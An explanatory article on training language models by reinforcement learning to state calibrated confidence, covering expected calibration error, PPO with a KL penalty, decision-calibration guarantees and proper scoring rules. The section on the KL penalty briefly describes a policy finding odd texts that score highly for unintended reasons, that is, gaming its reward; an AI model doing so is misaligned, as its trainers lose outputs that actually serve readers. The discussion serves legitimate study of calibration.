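# Reinforcement learning of calibrated confidence from readers' forecasts, scored by a proper scoring rule

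## What is the method for, and what does a newcomer need to know first?

Decision-based reinforcement learning trains a language model to write how sure it is of its claims, so that readers can form realistic estimates of what is likely to be true. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces fluent prose whether or not it has the relevant knowledge. It tends to state false claims, which researchers call hallucinations, as confidently as true ones. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed the method in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* to correct this. They argue that a confident falsehood leads a reader to make a bad decision with confidence. Refusing to answer is not ideal either, because it gives the reader no possible answers or probabilities for them.

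### One prompt, two paragraphs

Two of the sample paragraphs in Band and colleagues' paper are about the gene most commonly mutated in Tay-Sachs disease, an inherited disorder that damages the nervous system. They were written by two models built from Llama 2 7B, a small language model from Meta. The model trained on correctness alone wrote, without qualification, that the gene is HEXA, which is correct. The other model, trained with decision-based reinforcement learning, wrote that the gene is either HEXA or GAA, and put the likelihood at 70% for HEXA and 30% for GAA.

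Suppose a student is preparing a handout. She can copy the gene's name straight from the paragraph or spend ten minutes checking it first, and an error would take an hour to correct later. If she trusts the 70%, copying without checking would lose her 18 minutes on average (30% of 60), so she should check, and she already knows which rival to look up. At 90%, the expected loss would be 6 minutes, so she could copy the name without checking. She can't make this calculation from the flat paragraph. She can take the claim as certain or discount it out of a general distrust of chatbots, but the wording doesn't help her distinguish it from one that the model more or less made up.

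On this prompt, though, the flat paragraph is more useful to her. She copies HEXA, which is correct, and saves ten minutes. The hedged paragraph leads her to check something the model had right, and it also shows her a wrong gene.

Another biomedical prompt from the same paper concerned the GTPases (a family of enzymes) through which amino acids activate mTORC1, a protein complex that regulates cell growth. The right answer is the Rag GTPases. The model trained on correctness wrote "rapamycin-sensitive GTPases" with no sign of doubt, as it had with HEXA. The other model gave 70% to mTORC1, 20% to an enzyme called Rheb and 10% to the Rag GTPases. It had given 70% to the right answer in the earlier sample, but here it gave 70% to a wrong one. Neither sample alone shows whether 70% was the proper figure. To find out, one has to count how often the answers the model gives 70% turn out to be right.

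### Calibration and its usual measure

Take 100 claims to which a model has attached a confidence of 70%. If 70 of them are true, the model is calibrated at that level. If only 50 are true it is overconfident, and if 90 are true it is underconfident. Full calibration requires the match at every level of confidence $p$:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Calibration is different from knowledge. A model that gets most questions wrong can still be calibrated if it assigns low confidence to its answers.

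In practice confidences take many values and data are limited, so researchers group claims of similar confidence into bins. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used a summary number called the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

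Here $n$ is the number of claims, $B_m$ is the set of claims in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share of them that are true and $\text{conf}$ is their average stated confidence. A perfect score is 0.

For example, suppose a model makes 100 claims that fall into two confidence bins. It states 90% for 60 of them, and 48 of those (80%) are true, a gap of 0.10. It states 50% for the other 40, and 22 of those (55%) are true, a gap of 0.05. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the claims gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

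A different model could make the same 100 claims and give each one 70% confidence. Of these claims, 48 + 22 = 70 are true. All the claims fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy agree exactly, so the ECE is a perfect 0. But because every claim has the same confidence, the user learns nothing about which ones to check. Although the earlier model had a worse ECE, it separated its claims into a group that was right 80% of the time and a group that was right 55% of the time.

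This problem occurs in real evaluations. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. Their baseline gave every answer the same confidence, a constant chosen on the training questions. On a test set of multiplication and division problems, the constant had a calibration error of 8.5 points (on a close relative of ECE), while the trained model had 19.0 in one of the paper's tables and 10.6 in another. The constant did well only because these problems were about as hard for GPT-3 as the training problems. On another test set, which was much easier for GPT-3, the constant's error rose to 31.1, higher than the trained model's.

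Interpreting a low ECE therefore also requires checking how widely the confidences spread. The usual tool is the reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. A calibrated model with informative confidences produces points along the diagonal, while a model whose confidence always equals its average accuracy produces a single point.

### Reinforcement learning on a language model

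Language models usually learn new habits by imitating examples. This works poorly for stated confidence because the right percentage depends on what the particular model knows. Lin and colleagues note that GPT-3 outperformed most people on a computer security quiz but did much worse on short multiplications. Hedges copied from a human author would poorly match what such a model knows.

Reinforcement learning does without model answers. It needs only a grade for each finished text, and it runs in a loop:

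1. The training program draws a prompt $q$ from a stock of prompts.
2. The model writes a text $z$. In this setting the model goes by the name of *policy*, because one can see it as a rule, written $\pi(z \mid q)$, that gives each possible text a probability for a given prompt. The text is a random draw from those probabilities, so the same prompt may produce a flat paragraph on one draw and a hedged one on the next.
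3. A scoring procedure assigns the text a number, the *reward*.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights so that texts with a better reward than expected become more probable, and texts with a worse one less probable.

Then the loop repeats. The reward is for the whole text, so it doesn't show which sentence earned it, but over many thousands of texts the habits that go with high rewards become more common.

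For the fourth step, Band and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. Any batch of texts is a small, noisy sample, so a large adjustment based on one batch can ruin a model that wrote well before. To avoid this, PPO compares the probability of the model's text under the adjusted policy with its probability under the policy that wrote it. Once the ratio of the two has moved slightly away from 1 in the direction the reward favours, PPO gives no credit for moving it further, so the policy improves in many small steps.

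Short steps can still add up to a long journey, and the place where the policy ends up may be a bad one. A scoring procedure is only a stand-in for what the trainers want, and with enough practice a policy can find odd texts that score highly for reasons no one intended. The standard precaution is a penalty for distance from the starting model. Instead of the bare reward, the policy maximizes

$$\text{reward} \;-\; \beta \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(z \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(z \mid q)}$$

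where $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model from which training began (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage of imitation), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Band and colleagues settled on a $\beta$ of 0.1. If the policy has made a certain text ten times as probable as it was for the starting model, the logarithm is about 2.3 and the text loses 0.23 of its reward. It has to be worth that much more to be worth writing. Averaged over the texts the policy writes, the logarithm is a quantity known as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, hence the name *KL penalty*. It is zero when the two models give every text the same probability and positive otherwise.

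None of this machinery says where the reward should come from. For a paragraph full of hedged claims, that was the missing piece.

### Why earlier methods stop at short answers

Calibration research first developed around classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but worse calibrated, mostly because they were overconfident. The most effective fix they found, *temperature scaling*, was also one of the simplest. A classifier computes a raw score for each of its $K$ classes and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, $T$, before the conversion. A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and researchers choose its value using held-out examples. The top-ranked class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Temperature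 scaling reduced the ECE of one 100-class image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%.

The repair needs a list of classes, which free text doesn't have. The probabilities a language model assigns to strings of words are a poor substitute. Lin and colleagues point out that the same claim can be phrased in many ways, so each phrasing may have a low probability even when the phrasings together have a high one. Later training can make these probabilities a worse measure of confidence. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, studied chatbots that developers had tuned on human feedback. On three question-answering benchmarks, the confidence these models stated in words or numbers was typically better calibrated than their underlying probabilities, often with half the ECE.

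Stated confidence was thus the more promising route, and researchers had already studied it. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) used the term "linguistic calibration" for a match between the confidence a chatbot expresses and the chance that its answer is right. They asked trivia questions of BlenderBot, a conversational model from Facebook. It answered about 5% of them correctly but sounded confident on nearly 30%. They trained a separate predictor to estimate, from BlenderBot's internal state, whether an answer was right. A second version of the chatbot then rephrased the answer to sound confident or doubtful accordingly. The share of confident answers that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%. The number of confident answers fell from 1,062 to 72 on a test set of 3,793, which is appropriate for a chatbot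 that is nearly always wrong.

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to express its confidence in percentages rather than through tone of voice. They measured how often it got each type of arithmetic problem right, labelled its answers with that frequency, and trained it on roughly 10,000 of these examples. The model's stated confidence remained moderately calibrated on types of problem that were not in the training data. The researchers admit that the labels were crude, because an easy product such as 10 × 10 received the same low confidence as two-digit multiplication in general. They wrote that reinforcement learning, with a reward derived from a proper scoring rule (a formula for grading probabilities), would have been more principled, but they chose imitation partly because it was easier to run.

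In both studies each question had a single short answer, with one confidence and one verdict of right or wrong. A paragraph can make several claims that differ in confidence and correctness, so one confidence and one verdict can't describe the whole paragraph. For example, the hedged text on Tay-Sachs disease gives 70% to HEXA, which is correct. It also states, hedged only with "I believe", that GAA produces beta-glucuronidase, which is false (the gene encodes acid alpha-glucosidase). Finally, it expresses confidence that the mutations lead to a build-up of toxic substances in the nervous system, which is true of Tay-Sachs.

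One could split the paragraph into claims and treat each separately. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) treats a response as a sequence of assertions, each with its own degree of decisiveness. In its example, a model states without hedging that Barack Obama is an American politician, then uses "I think" and "I'm not sure" when adding that he was born in 1961. But the study tests whether the wording matches the model's internal confidence, and a model can pass that test even if its internal confidence is badly calibrated.

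Checking every claim against the facts would close that gap, but as a training reward it could overlook how much more readers need some claims than others. Asked which classic book has a boy hiding in a barrel of apples, Band and colleagues' model gave *Treasure Island* a 75% probability and ended by stating with certainty that the tale "has become beloved by generations of readers". If every claim counted equally, a policy could earn reward by adding safe sentences like that one, which don't help a reader who wants the title. Researchers were still comparing remedies for long texts a year later. *UNCLE* (2025), a benchmark for expressions of uncertainty in long-form writing, tested four ways of prompting a model and three ways of training it.

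Band and colleagues grade a reader's forecast rather than the model's text itself. The reader relies only on that text to assign a probability to each possible answer to a related question, such as which gene is most commonly mutated in Tay-Sachs disease. A proper scoring rule compares those probabilities with the correct answer, and the score is the model's reward.

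## How can a paragraph be graded as a forecast?

Band and colleagues get from a paragraph to a forecast by following a user from her first prompt to a decision she later makes with the text's help.

### From the prompt to the loss

Their running example is a doctor who uses a language model to write up a patient. The chain has six steps:

1. The doctor gives the model an open-ended prompt, the *query* $q$, such as a request for a clinical note.
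2. The model writes a text $z$.
3. Later she faces a *question* $x$ connected with the query, such as which condition the patient has. The question has a correct answer $y$, which she doesn't know.
4. With the text in hand, she assigns a probability to each possible answer, perhaps 20% to condition A and 80% to condition B. The rule that leads from a question and a text to these probabilities is the *reader function* $f$. Its output $f(x,z)$ is the forecast, and $f(x,z)_y$ is the probability that the forecast gives to answer $y$.
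5. She chooses an action $a$, here a treatment. A loss function $L(a,y)$ sets out how bad each action is for each possible truth, and a rational user picks the action with the lowest expected loss under her forecast:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim f(x,z)}\bigl[L(a,\hat y)\bigr]$$

6. The truth comes out, and she suffers the loss $L(a^*,y)$.

The action in step 5 need not match the most likely answer. Suppose treating for A when the patient has B carries a loss of 1, treating for B when the patient has A carries a loss of 10, and the right treatment carries no loss. Under the 20/80 forecast, the expected loss is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for treating A and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for treating B. The doctor should treat for A, even though B is four times as likely. A text that named only B would have led her to the worse choice.

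Band and colleagues base the model's reward on the forecast in step 4, because grading a forecast requires only a correct answer, and question-answer datasets contain many of these. They considered the more obvious reward, the loss in step 6 with its sign reversed, but judged it impractical because the trainers would have to trace what users learned from each text through to their decisions and then collect the results.

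Grading only the reader's probabilities for the question at hand also solves the problem of paragraphs with many claims. A safe but empty sentence at the end of a paragraph doesn't affect the grade unless it changes those probabilities.

### Calibration for a particular reader

Band and colleagues aim to make a model *linguistically calibrated* with respect to a reader $f$, meaning that the reader's forecasts are calibrated over the joint distribution $p(x,y,z)$. This distribution describes how often each combination of question $x$, answer $y$ and text $z$ comes up.

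Calibration in this sense depends on both the model and the reader. Suppose a model writes "probably" before claims that are true 60% of the time. A reader who takes the word to mean 60% will make calibrated forecasts from its texts, while one who takes it to mean 80% will be overconfident. Percentages leave less room for readers to interpret the same text differently.

Calibration still means a match with frequencies, now over all the questions and texts that the reader meets. A forecast with several possible answers can match them more or less closely, and Band and colleagues take over three standard forms of calibration from research on classifiers. The weakest is *confidence calibration*, which concerns only the reader's top answer. Among the cases where she gives her top answer probability $\beta$, that answer must be correct in a share $\beta$ of them:

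$$\Pr\bigl(Y = \arg\max_y f(x,z)_y \;\big|\; \max_y f(x,z)_y = \beta\bigr) = \beta$$

The expected calibration error (ECE) estimates how far a reader's forecasts are from this form of calibration, but it does not measure how well calibrated the probabilities further down her list are.

*Classwise calibration* requires the match for every answer $y$, whether or not it comes top:

$$\Pr\bigl(Y = y \mid f(x,z)_y = \beta\bigr) = \beta$$

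Suppose the forecast is 70% A and 30% B for each of 100 patients, and 30% A and 70% B for each of another 100. In the first group 60 patients have A, and in the second 80 have B. The top answer is right for 140 of the 200 patients, or 70%, so the forecasts are confidence calibrated. But only 60% of the patients given a 70% chance of A have A, while 80% of those given a 70% chance of B have B. These errors cancel out only because confidence calibration pools the two conditions.

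*Distribution calibration*, the strongest form, applies to the whole list of probabilities at once. Among the cases with the forecast $p$, the frequencies of all the answers must equal $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_y \mid f(x,z) = p\bigr] = p$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_y$ is a list with a 1 for the correct answer and 0 everywhere else, so its average over a group of cases is the list of frequencies in that group. The following invented forecasts for 300 patients pass the classwise test and fail this one:

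| Forecast for A, B, C | Patients | Have A | Have B | Have C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 100 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 40%, 20%, 40% | 100 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 100 | 20 | 50 | 30 |

Condition A is forecast at 40% for 200 patients, and 80 of them have it. It is forecast at 20% for the other 100, and 20 of them have it. The same holds for B and C. But a doctor who sees the forecast "40%, 40%, 20%" will think A and B are equally likely, when A is much more common among patients given that forecast.

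Distribution calibration is infeasible in most practical settings. Checking it requires data on every different forecast, and the number of different forecasts can grow exponentially with the number of possible answers (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*). An open-ended question has a vast number of possible answers, because any string of words could be an answer.

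### What "decision-based" means

The reward in training depends only on the forecast and the correct answer. Despite what the name suggests, training doesn't involve decisions, so nobody chooses a treatment and no loss from such a choice enters the reward.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses people's decisions to train a language model. Volunteers judged whether short texts came from a person or an AI model, with hints from language models on what to look for. The researchers used 21,263 judgements from 2,452 people to train a simulator that predicts how people will choose. They then trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write hints that led the simulated people to the correct choice. In a separate experiment, people who read the new hints reached an estimated accuracy of 63.7%, which was 8 to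 12% above the comparison methods.

Shu and colleagues have direct evidence about human choices, but only for one task and one measure of success. Band and colleagues want texts that serve users with many different loss functions, most of which the trainers will never know. They therefore need a general reason to expect better forecasts to lead to better decisions, and they take it from a theorem by Zhao and colleagues.

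### The two guarantees

Zhao and colleagues imagine a company that sells one set of disease predictions to many clinics. The clinics have different treatments and costs, so the company can't tune its predictions to any one of them. It can instead offer a form of calibration that holds for a whole class of losses.

Suppose a user has a decision rule $\delta$, which assigns an action to each forecast. Before she knows any outcomes, she can compute the average loss she would suffer if her forecasts were the true probabilities. This is her simulated loss. Her true loss is the average once the real answers are in. The forecasts are *decision calibrated* for a class of losses $\mathcal{L}$ if the two are equal,

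$$\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim f(x,z)}\bigl[L(\delta(f(x,z)),\hat y)\bigr] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x)}\bigl[L(\delta(f(x,z)),y)\bigr],$$

for every loss $L$ in the class and every rule $\delta$ that would be the best response to some loss in the class.

This gives the user *accurate loss estimation*: she knows in advance how much her decisions will cost her on average. She also gets *no regret*, meaning that the action that looks best under the forecast does at least as well, on average, as any other rule in the class. The proof takes one line. Call the rule that picks the best-looking action $\delta_L$ and any rival $\delta'$. Then

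$$\text{true}(\delta_L) = \text{simulated}(\delta_L) \le \text{simulated}(\delta') = \text{true}(\delta').$$

The inequality holds because $\delta_L$ minimizes the simulated loss for every forecast, and both equalities are decision calibration.

Zhao and colleagues then proved that each familiar form of calibration is the same thing as decision calibration for a particular class of losses:

| Form of calibration | Decisions that the guarantees cover |
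|---|---|
| Confidence | Give the likeliest answer, or refrain at a fixed cost |
| Classwise | Affirm or deny one particular answer, or refrain, with separate costs for false positives and false negatives |
| Distribution | Any decision, with any actions and any losses |

The differences matter to the doctor who must not miss condition A. Her choice depends on whether A's 20% is accurate. Classwise calibration gives her assurance about that number, but confidence calibration doesn't, because it covers only the top answer and A isn't the top answer.

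Band and colleagues extend this to text in their Theorem B.4. Both guarantees hold for a user's decisions if the model is linguistically calibrated for her reader function in one of the three forms, her loss belongs to the class for that form, and the answer doesn't depend on the query or the text once the question is fixed. The proof treats the reader as a classifier whose input is the question and the text, then applies the theorem of Zhao and colleagues.

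### Answer or refrain

Confidence calibration covers a simple decision in which a user can answer a question or say "I don't know". A right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong one has a loss of 1, and refraining has a loss of 0.3. If her confidence in the top answer is $c$, answering has an expected loss of $1 - c$, so she should answer only when $c$ is above 0.7. The student with the Tay-Sachs handout faces the same choice, with losses measured in minutes. Checking takes a sixth of the time she would lose to an error, so she should check when her confidence is below about 83%. She did check at 70%, and would not have at 90%.

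Suppose a model states its claims with complete certainty, but only 60% of them are true. The user believes it and answers every time, expecting a loss of 0, but her average loss is 0.4. Both guarantees fail, because her estimate was wrong and a different rule, refraining every time, would have lowered her average loss to 0.3.

If the text instead gives each claim a 60% probability, the reader expects to lose 0.4 by answering and 0.3 by refraining, so she refrains and loses 0.3, as expected. This is a quarter less than she lost before, with no change in the model's knowledge.

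Calibration might not change her decision if the loss from refraining were different. If that loss were 0.5, she should still answer at 60% confidence, as she did when the text sounded certain. Her average loss is 0.4 either way, and calibration only corrects the loss she expects. Zhao and colleagues found something similar with real data when they adjusted a skin lesion classifier, which was about 90% accurate, for decision calibration. In an example where a hospital chooses whether to treat, the true loss had generally been much greater than the predicted loss, and the adjustment made the two almost equal. Across 500 randomly generated loss functions, the adjustment improved decisions only slightly.

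Even perfectly calibrated forecasts can be improved. Suppose the model can tell that half of its claims are 90% likely and the other half 30%, for the same average of 60%. With the loss for refraining back at 0.3, the user answers in the 90% cases, at an expected loss of 0.1, and refrains in the rest. Her average loss falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The texts that gave every claim 60% were also perfectly calibrated, but the no-regret guarantee applies only to rules that use the forecasts she has, so she could still do better with more informative forecasts.

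### Where the assumptions can fail

The assumption that the answer is independent of the query and the text, given the question, is harmless for trivia. What the model writes about *Treasure Island* can't change which book has the boy in the apple barrel. The assumption could fail if the query contained facts that the question leaves out, such as a patient's test results. This would do limited damage, because the proof uses the assumption only to replace $p(y \mid x,z)$, the probability of the answer given both question and text, with $p(y \mid x)$. Without it, the guarantees still hold in terms of $p(y \mid x,z)$. The failure would be more serious if the text influenced the outcome. A widely read paragraph that gives a bank a 60% chance of collapse might start a run on it, and calibration measured on old questions would be little help in predicting that effect.

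The guarantees also hold only on average over a particular mix of questions. Band and colleagues assume in their theory that training uses the questions users will face, but they trained on trivia. With a simulated reader, their calibrated model had an ECE of 0.108 on trivia questions like those in training and 0.342 on biomedical ones. A doctor who relied on the trivia figure would greatly underestimate how miscalibrated her forecasts were.

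Even when the mix is right, a good average doesn't guarantee good results for a single case or an identifiable subgroup. Zhao and colleagues warn that a clinic can't use their result to assure an individual patient that her expected loss is low. A model could be overconfident about rare diseases and underconfident about common ones and still look calibrated overall.

The third assumption is that the user acts rationally on the forecast. Whether people do is an empirical question for later, but even a calibrated forecast can fail to lead a perfectly rational user to the best decision if she knows something the model doesn't. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) studied users who weigh a classifier's confidence against their own. A user who relies on calibrated confidence alone does best by acting when it passes a threshold.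 If she also has a view of her own, a sensible rule is one under which more confidence, hers or the classifier's, never makes her less inclined to act. They proved that there are infinitely many situations in which no such rule reaches the best result, even though the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A model and a doctor each estimate whether a treatment will help, and there are 100 patients in each cell:

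| Patients whom the treatment would help | Model's confidence 40% | Model's confidence 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubtful | 10 | 80 |
| Doctor confident | 70 | 40 |

The model is calibrated, since the treatment would help 80 of the 200 patients in the 40% column and 120 of the 200 in the 60% column. The doctor's own judgement is also informative, since the treatment would help 110 of the patients she feels confident about and 90 of the others. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a doctor who follows the model alone makes the right choice for 60% of the patients, as the forecasts lead her to expect. The best sensible rule, which is right for 70% of the patients, is to treat everyone except those in the 40% column whom she doesn't feel confident about.

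The best rule is right for 75% of patients, but she is unlikely to think of it. Among the patients she feels confident about, she would have to treat those for whom the model's confidence is low and leave untreated those for whom it is high. The model's confidence is accurate only on average over what she knows, and within this group treatment is more often the right choice when the model's confidence is low.

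Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a further condition, *human alignment*, to rule this out. Roughly, the outcome must never become less likely as either the model's or the user's confidence rises. Under perfect alignment, at least one of the best rules is always a sensible one. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) adds that perfect alignment can make the best rule quicker to learn.

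Band and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding what readers know from other sources. Their reader function takes only the question and the text as inputs, so it leaves out what a doctor notices when she examines a patient. In their evaluations, they also told readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer. The guarantees therefore fit a user who depends on the model for her information better than they fit an expert who wants a second opinion.

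### When calibration is only approximate

No real model is perfectly calibrated, so it matters how quickly the guarantees weaken. Zhao and colleagues define an approximate version in which simulated and true loss may differ by up to $\epsilon$ times the size of the largest losses. Each equality in the one-line proof then holds to within that amount. The user's estimate of her loss is off by at most that amount, and if she chooses the action that looks best, her loss is at most twice that amount higher than under a rival rule.

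*Swap regret* also measures the damage. It is the amount a user could have gained by consistently replacing one of her actions with another. When the text expressed false certainty, replacing every "answer" with "refrain" would have gained her 0.1. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) shows that a user's swap regret equals what she would gain if someone recalibrated the forecasts for her. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) states that, for questions with two possible outcomes, forecasts are perfectly calibrated exactly when no user has any swap regret. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) explains that even when calibration is imperfect, a low calibration error of the ECE type implies low swap regret for every user who takes the action that looks best given the forecast.

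In the refrain decision, miscalibration changes the expected loss from answering by the gap between confidence and accuracy, and does not change the loss from refraining. A user who makes the wrong choice therefore loses at most the gap at that level of confidence. Her average regret is at most the ECE, except that the ECE misses gaps that cancel within a bin. With an ECE of 0.108, miscalibration adds an average loss of at most about 11% of the loss from a wrong answer, whatever the loss from refraining. With the biomedical ECE of 0.342, the limit is about a third.

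The ECE gives no such limit for decisions that depend on the whole forecast, because it covers only the top answer. Theorists are still working on forecasts with many dimensions. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026) shows that certain strong bounds on swap regret, if they held for any number of user actions, would amount to a breakthrough on calibration error. Zhao and colleagues offer a practical compromise, which is to limit the number of actions. Calibration for all decisions with, say, three options needs far less data than distribution calibration, and it covers many choices that confidence calibration doesn't. Band and colleagues didn't use this form of calibration.

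Training also may not produce the calibrated reader that Theorem B.4 assumes, because it only raises a score. The score is strictly proper, so reaching its maximum would make the reader's forecasts equal the true probabilities, but a small model with limited knowledge won't reach it. Band and colleagues acknowledge that a score near the maximum doesn't guarantee even the weaker forms of calibration. They rely on the experience that classifiers trained this way tend to be roughly calibrated.

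Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) offer a partial explanation in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* They proved that a predictor has a smoothed form of calibration if no gradual adjustment of its outputs would improve its score by much, even if it doesn't know the true probabilities. The reader's forecasts would fail this condition if, for example, lowering every 80% to 65% and shifting the neighbouring values to match noticeably raised the average reward.

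## Why does a proper scoring rule favour the true probability?

Band and colleagues reward the model with the logarithm of the probability that the reader's forecast gives to the correct answer:

$$R(f(x,z),\,y) = \log f(x,z)_y$$

The reward is 0 if the reader is certain of the correct answer, and it falls as the probability the reader gives that answer falls. For the two biomedical prompts discussed earlier, a reader who accepts the hedged paragraphs at face value gives HEXA 70% and the Rag GTPases 10%, so the rewards are log 0.7 = −0.36 and log 0.1 = −2.30. The rewards for the flat paragraphs would be 0 for HEXA and minus infinity for the GTPases, because a reader who is certain of a wrong answer gives the right one a probability of 0.

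The hedged pair therefore gets the better log score. But a reward that merely favoured hedging would teach the model to hedge everything, and the aim is accurate percentages. The log score favours them because it is *strictly proper*.

Suppose a forecaster assigns the probabilities $p$ to the possible answers, while the true probabilities are $q$. If $S(p,y)$ is her score when $y$ is correct, her expected score is

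$$S(p,q) = \sum_y q_y\, S(p,y)$$

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as *proper* if $S(q,q) \ge S(p,q)$ for every $p$ and $q$, where $S(p,q)$ is the average score of forecast $p$ when the true probabilities are $q$. This means that no forecast scores higher on average than the true probabilities. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other forecast scores lower on average.

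### Stating 90% when the truth is 60%

The table compares two rewards for a question with two possible answers, A and B, where A is right 60% of the time. One is the log score, and the other is a linear reward equal to the probability given to the correct answer.

| Forecast for A | Log score if A is right | Log score if B is right | Expected log score | Expected linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
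| 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.67 | 0.52 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.98 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | 0.60 |

When the true probability is 60%, the expected log score is higher for a forecast of 60% than for 90%, but the expected linear reward is higher for 90%. The expected linear reward for a forecast $p$ is $0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$, which is highest at $p = 1$. A policy trained on it would learn to state 100% for anything more likely than not. Gneiting and Raftery note that the linear score is improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

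Suppose A is right in 60 cases out of 100. In those 60 cases, a text that gives A a 90% probability earns a higher reward than one that gives it 60%. In the other 40 it earns less, and by a much larger margin, so its average reward is lower. During reinforcement learning, the policy receives one reward at a time, and most of these rewards favour the 90% text. Training therefore shifts the policy towards the 60% text only over many prompts of this kind.

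A score can be proper without being strictly proper. The zero-one score gives 1 if the forecast's top answer is right and 0 otherwise. In the example, every forecast above 50% for A scores 0.6 on average, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer 60% to 99%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) finds the same problem in the usual reward for training models to reason, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model had good reason to believe.

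### Two short proofs

For the log score, subtract what a forecast $p$ earns on average from what the true probabilities $q$ earn:

$$S(q,q) - S(p,q) = \sum_y q_y \log q_y - \sum_y q_y \log p_y = \sum_y q_y \log \frac{q_y}{p_y}$$

This shortfall is the KL divergence, which also measures the policy's distance from the starting model in the penalty described earlier. To prove that it is never negative, use the fact that $\log t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$, with equality only at $t = 1$. Setting $t = p_y/q_y$ and adding up over the answers with $q_y > 0$ gives

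$$\sum_y q_y \log \frac{p_y}{q_y} \;\le\; \sum_y q_y\left(\frac{p_y}{q_y} - 1\right) = \sum_y p_y - \sum_y q_y \;\le\; 0$$

The left side is the negative of the shortfall, so the shortfall is at least 0 and equals 0 only if $p_y = q_y$ for every answer. In the example, the shortfall is 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1) = 0.31, the difference between −0.67 and −0.98.

The last inequality requires the forecast's probabilities to add up to no more than 1. A forecaster who could give every answer 100% would always score 0, so Band and colleagues' training reward penalizes totals other than 1.

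The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, with a minus sign when it serves as a reward. With two answers it is enough to follow the probability $p$ of A, since counting both answers only doubles every number. The reward is $-(1-p)^2$ if A is right and $-p^2$ if it isn't. If A's true probability is $q$, the expected reward and its derivative are

$$-q(1-p)^2 - (1-q)p^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2q(1-p) - 2(1-q)p = 2(q - p)$$

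The expected reward peaks when the forecast $p$ equals the true probability $q$, because its derivative with respect to $p$ is positive when $p$ is below $q$ and negative when $p$ is above $q$. Any other forecast lowers the expected reward by $(p-q)^2$, which is 0.09 for a forecast of 90% when the true probability is 60%.

Both expected scores are nearly flat around the peak. Stating 65% instead of the true 60% lowers the expected log score by only about 0.005, compared with 0.31 for stating 90%. This flatness matters under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, where the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each text by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the text's average reward, and then rescales. Suppose the starting model wrote 60%, 65% and 90% equally often for such claims. With the plain log score as the reward and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the ideal policy would write 60%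 about 22 times as often as 90%, but only 1.06 times as often as 65%. The training therefore strongly discourages gross overconfidence but only weakly favours the exact percentage over nearby ones.

### When the answer is already settled

The score is highest when the reader's forecast equals $p(y \mid x)$. If a question has one right answer, that distribution gives it a probability of 100%. For example, HEXA is the gene most commonly mutated in Tay-Sachs disease, so a 70% forecast for HEXA is too low. With no limit on the model's knowledge, the best forecast would always give the right answer 100%.

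A probability such as 70% is meaningful only relative to what the forecaster can work out. Damani and colleagues observe that once a model has given an answer, the objective probability that the answer is correct is either 0 or 1, but a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain. Holzmann and Eulert (2014) prove in *The role of the information set for forecasting* that, among all forecasts based on the same information, the conditional probability of the outcome given that information has the best expected score under any strictly proper rule.

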